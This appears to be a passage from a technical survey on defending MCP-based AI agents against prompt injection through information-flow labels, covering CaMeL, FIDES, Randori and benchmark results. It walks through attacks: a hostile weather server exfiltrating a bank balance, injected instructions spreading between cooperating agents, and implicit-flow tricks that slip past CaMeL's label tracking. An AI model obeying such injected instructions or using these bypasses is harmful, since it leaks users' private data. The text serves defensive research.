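A similar argument broke out over local servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the security company OX Security found it could run any command through the official MCP code for starting a local server, even if the server then failed to start. Anthropic called this expected behaviour, since the user has to approve the change, and held developers responsible for securing their own code. OX Security replied that tens of thousands of developers couldn't each be expected to find and fix a weakness in the official libraries. This case is about running commands,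 but the objection also applies to shared contexts, because many hosts won't have any boundaries if each has to design its own.

Only the host can separate servers, because only the host assembles the context. No message format can keep a weather server's text out of that context, and a server can't tell from the calls it receives whether the host has isolated it. The protocol's maintainers could still require hosts to separate servers, and could standardise the information that hosts need. Croce and South propose that servers declare at installation which other servers they need to interact with, and that users be able to mark a server as "sensitive" to restrict its connections. Even a dishonest weather server would then have to either declare that it needs to interact with the user's bank, which the user could see, or lose access to it.

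Either approach needs hosts and servers to adopt it. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers remain unsigned, users will leave AttestMCP in its permissive mode and lose its benefit. Users could also resist compulsory separation, since strict isolation stopped about a third of their test tasks from working.

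## Tracking where data came from and limiting where it may go

Strict isolation broke about a third of Maloyan and Namiot's test tasks, because some tasks need data to pass between servers. Asking the user to confirm each transfer works only if the host knows where the data came from. Information-flow control lets the host track this. The host labels each piece of data as it arrives, works out a label for anything the assistant derives from it, and checks the labels before every tool call. These checks run in ordinary code, so servers can share a conversation under rules that the model can't change.

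### Two labels and two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt a method that computer scientists have used since the 1970s. Every item *x* carries two labels:

- *t*(*x*) is T if the item comes from a trusted source and U if it doesn't.
- *R*(*x*) is the set of people and services that may read it.

Anything the assistant makes from items *x* and *y* has trust label T only if *t*(*x*) and *t*(*y*) are both T, and its readers are *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*), the readers the two items have in common. It's hard to tell which parts of the context a model used, so by default the host gives everything the model writes the combined label of the whole context.

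The host then applies two rules:

- The action rule: it allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if everything that influenced the call has the label T.
- The sending rule: it sends *x* to a set of recipients *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*(*x*), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about the company's prototypes, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Only people allowed to read both emails may read what the assistant writes after reading them. That set is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the host won't send the text to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the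 host could send him the reply.

### The weather-and-bank theft, label by label

The same rules apply to the theft that Croce and South carried out.

| Step | What enters the context | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The user's own words | T, everyone | T, everyone |
| 1 | The weather server's template | U, everyone | U, everyone |
| 2 | The forecast | U, everyone | U, everyone |
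| 3 | The balance | T, {user, bank} | U, {user, bank} |
| 4 | Nothing, because the host refuses the call | None | U, {user, bank} |

The host allows step 3 because reading a balance changes nothing and reveals nothing new to the bank. At step 4 the model writes the balance into a call to the weather server. The sending rule blocks the call because that text has the readers {user, bank}, which don't include the weather server. The host doesn't have to recognise the number as a balance, and writing it in words or in code wouldn't help the attacker, because the label covers whatever the model writes.

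A payment at this point would break the action rule because the context is labeled U. Paying the tennis club using an account number from the weather report would also break the rule, because the number's label shows where it came from.

The labels have to depend on who wrote the text. MCP delivers the template as a message from the user, and Costa and colleagues treat user messages and tool descriptions as trusted by default. With a stranger's server, the host would have to label both the template and the tool descriptions U. The context would then be untrusted before the user typed anything, and the action rule would refuse every payment in that session. The sending rule would still protect the balance because it ignores *t*. To allow payments, the host would need descriptions that someone trustworthy had reviewed, or a separate context for the weather server.

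The sending rule attaches permission to the data instead of the deputy. Hardy's compiler could overwrite the billing file because the compiler held a licence, regardless of who had supplied the file name. Here the balance is labelled with its own list of permitted readers in every call, and the assistant's permission to use the weather tool doesn't add to that list. The action rule works similarly for authority to act. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, which presents a formal language for writing AI agents, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) interpret a capability as a token of trusted origin that a tool requires before it acts. A compiler built on this principle would have recorded that the file name came from the user and refused to use its own licence on it.

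### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, combines labels with the dual-model pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools to call and in what order, before the assistant has read any untrusted data.
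2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the tool results in variables.
3. Where the program needs something from a piece of text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

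Suppose the program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. The program then runs as written and sends the meeting time to the attacker. Only a policy that checks where the recipient's address came from would stop this, which is why CaMeL needs labels as well as a fixed plan.

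Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests that Maloyan and Namiot also adapted. The banking part has 16 tasks, which they ran three times each, and nine attacks that can be combined with every task. They compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they wrote in their own programming language, where tracking is always on. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish. The last column below adds up the two classes of attack they report.

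| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

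The fixed plan provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with comparable task performance, though in these reruns that held only with the policies off. The rates are imprecise because there were only 16 distinct tasks, but Garby and colleagues cite the same effect in a similar system, TypeGuard, whose policies cut its completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8.

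In one of CaMeL's failures with policies off, the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran, even though the plan was fixed.

CaMeL also checks the policy for each tool call only when the program reaches that call, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan beforehand with a model checker, a program that explores every path through the plan. It returns any path that breaks a rule, and the planner tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

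The guarantee doesn't extend automatically to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents with policies off. One coordinated, one read a database and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and added the email to its plan. A bank sub-agent that receives a weather summary in its instructions would be exposed in the same way.

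The fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The last two figures are close, so the benchmark rarely tests this weakness, but the Slack example shows that an attacker who knows about it can exploit it. Agents also complete fewer tasks with the fix, though the loss is smaller with stronger models.

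### FIDES: labels inside the agent loop

In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the model chooses one step at a time, as usual. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To post three emails to Slack, the model calls the mail tool, gets a variable name back and passes it to the Slack tool. To post a summary, it asks a quarantined model to write one into another variable.

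Sometimes the model has to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. It can open the variable, but the contents then lower the label of the whole context and restrict later calls. It can also have the quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES records the form in the label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text. For example, to add a meeting that someone proposed by email, the model asks the quarantined model whether the email contains a proposal. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without reading them.

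Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on all 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover four simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. These counts exclude attacks that the researchers, reading the successes by hand, found the benchmark had misjudged. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, with a simple average of the four columns added.

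| Assistant | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

In the middle row, the host labels a whole context and does nothing else. As soon as the model reads one untrusted email, the host refuses most of what the user wanted done, and task completion falls by half. Hiding data in variables recovers some of that loss. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary assistant. That is correct when the comparison is with the middle row, but an assistant without protection completes 34 percentage points more than FIDES. Stronger models narrow the gap because they use the variables better. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks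 instead of 41%.

AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers gave the label U to every field that at least one of its attacks used. The host therefore had labels that fitted the attacks in advance. The zero result is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often people would get them right.

Costa and colleagues' action rule covers a call and all its arguments, but they say the policies in their tests do not check arguments. Under such a policy, an untrusted account number in a variable could still end up in a payment the user asked for.

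### Leaks that copy nothing

An assistant can reveal a secret by making a call that doesn't contain it. Suppose the assistant calls the weather server only if the bank balance is over £1,000. The call contains just a city name, but the server's owner can infer from its arrival that the balance is over £1,000. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no tests like this are enough to find any balance under £10,000 to the penny, because there are a million possible balances and 2²⁰ is more than that.

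FIDES doesn't prevent this. Its guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers restricted data that the assistant passes on but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because they thought one that also covered such inferences would amount to banning every tool with public effects once the assistant had used a tool that might read a secret.

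CaMeL goes further and blocks any email sent from inside a branch that depends on the balance. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. A program starts with two flags, both set. If the balance is high, it clears the first flag. If the first flag is still set, it clears the second. The second flag therefore stays set only when the balance is high. CaMeL restricts a variable only when the program writes to it, and when the balance is high, the program leaves the second flag unchanged. CaMeL therefore still treats that flag as public, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high.

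CaMeL's retry loop also leaks data because it runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact through whether the policy blocked it, and nothing limits the number of attempts.

An attacker who can only send a hostile email has no obvious way to make the planner produce such a program. The risk is greater on MCP because the planner normally reads tool descriptions that the servers wrote.

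Garby and colleagues track every step, including retries, and prove that the tracking is sound. They wrote their interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that restricted data can't affect what an observer sees, apart from whether a program finishes. Randori does its trial and error against simulated tools, so that no real secret influences the attempts, and only then runs the finished program. It completed as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, which suggests that stricter tracking needn't reduce the number of tasks completed. In these tests, though, the bank account and files were also simulated inside the language, and the researchers list connections to real outside tools as future work.

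### Exceptions, and tasks that depend on untrusted text

Users often want something that the rules forbid. The labels can justify an exception when the context contains nothing untrusted. If Alex then tells the assistant to send Marco the sales figures, the host can treat the release as Alex's own decision. Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat service allows messages from a trusted context. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and asks the user before sending anything that one of them isn't entitled to read.

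The other common exception is endorsement, in which someone vouches for untrusted data and the host changes its label to T. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an email that lists ten things to do. Once the assistant has read it, each job needs the user's approval, but if the user endorses the email first, one approval covers all ten. Their agent, Prudentia, knows the labels and policies and tries to plan around them. Prudentia doesn't offer the matching exception for secrecy, a general release of private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the particular call.

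Kolluri and colleagues also dispute how researchers measure lost usefulness. The usual comparison counts a task as failed if the host blocks one call, while the unprotected assistant may act without restriction. They argue that assistants already ask before consequential actions, so the fair measure is how often a person has to step in. Basic label tracking reduced approvals on AgentDojo by up to a factor of 1.5 without lowering task completion, and Prudentia reduced them by up to a factor of 1.9. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

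Users will probably also read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them, because approval easily becomes a habit. But the researchers counted prompts in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve each one. The figures don't measure how often a user would endorse a hostile email, and one wrong endorsement lets through everything that follows from it.

Randori lets the planner write endorsements into its program before reading any outside data. On MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 of 48 tasks with endorsements and 26 without them. With endorsements, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the assistant to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

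Flow control can't handle that request well. The labels show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the file still says what the user expects. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the general point that a dual-model design can't do a task whose required steps appear only in untrusted data. FIDES's fixed answers help when the planner can list the possible steps in advance, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, but they don't help with "do what the file says". Costa and colleagues classed 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as ones where the next step depends on data. Garby and colleagues point out that four separately built systems ended up with the same few failures, and interpret this as the limit of the method. For tasks whose steps come from untrusted data, the host can only refuse or ask the user.

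### Labels for MCP servers

MCP doesn't yet have standard labels. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that the protocol has no field for a server to declare how sensitive the data it handles may be, nor does the host check that the server's level is high enough. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the group reviewing draft proposals for new hints is also considering hints on tool responses. Flow control needs labels on responses because the same GitHub tool can return a public file in one call and a private one in the next.

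Microsoft's prototypes put labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP provides for extra information, so hosts that don't support them can ignore them. GitHub's server can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. A host using these labels would stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub, because it would refuse to post to a public repository once the context contained both untrusted and private content. Separating servers couldn't stop that attack. GitHub's server only supplies the labels, and a separate service enforces them, according to the documentation for the server's label package, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). GitHub's Copilot CLI has experimental support for enforcing them, but only for some of the GitHub server's tools and for no other MCP server.

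For other servers, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds the labels. Someone has to write a schema for each tool's output and a function that labels the results, and write or choose a policy. A quicker method derives rules from MCP's existing hints. A tool marked as read-only but open to the outside world may receive only public data, which would keep the balance from an honestly described weather tool. A tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world can run without restriction. A hostile weather server could mark its tool that way, so the quicker method is safe only for servers the user already trusts.

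*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis (Ntousakis, 2026), labels tools instead of data to reduce this work. Its gateway, SAMOS, gives each tool a high or low confidentiality level for reading and another for writing, and tracks one level for the whole session. In the GitHub case, the session becomes public when the assistant reads the public issue, and the gateway then refuses to open a private repository. SAMOS would stop the weather-and-bank theft a step earlier than the sending rule, but it would also block a user's question about whether they can afford a taxi if it rains. The thesis assumes that the tools are honest, reports one case study, and does not measure how much usefulness is lost.

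*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) has an administrator, rather than the server, set the labels. The administrator's policy gives each item a set of tags and each destination a set of tags it may receive, and an item may go only to a destination allowed to receive all its tags. The paper defines a violation over the whole sequence of requests that a destination receives, so leaking information by whether a request is sent would also count.

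*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested several kinds of control on real MCP services. Two of them, a limit on what a session may do after reading sensitive data and a policy system called ChainCaps, prevented forbidden copies of a secret. But they also blocked an unrelated note that the user sent afterwards and a legitimate copy to a private destination. The delay was small, with the slowest controller in a like-for-like comparison adding about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3. More seriously, every kind of control released the secret when the label on its source was missing or wrong.

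The default settings therefore matter. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes an experimental version of FIDES that treats results from unlabelled tools as untrusted and public. The documentation calls this secure by default. That is right for the action rule, since data from a weather server the developer forgot to label can't trigger a payment. But it is wrong for the sending rule. If a developer forgets to label the bank's server, the balance counts as public, and the host would let the assistant send it to the weather tool. The action rule wouldn't block this, because the weather tool, like any tool that fetches outside data, has to be able to run in an untrusted context.
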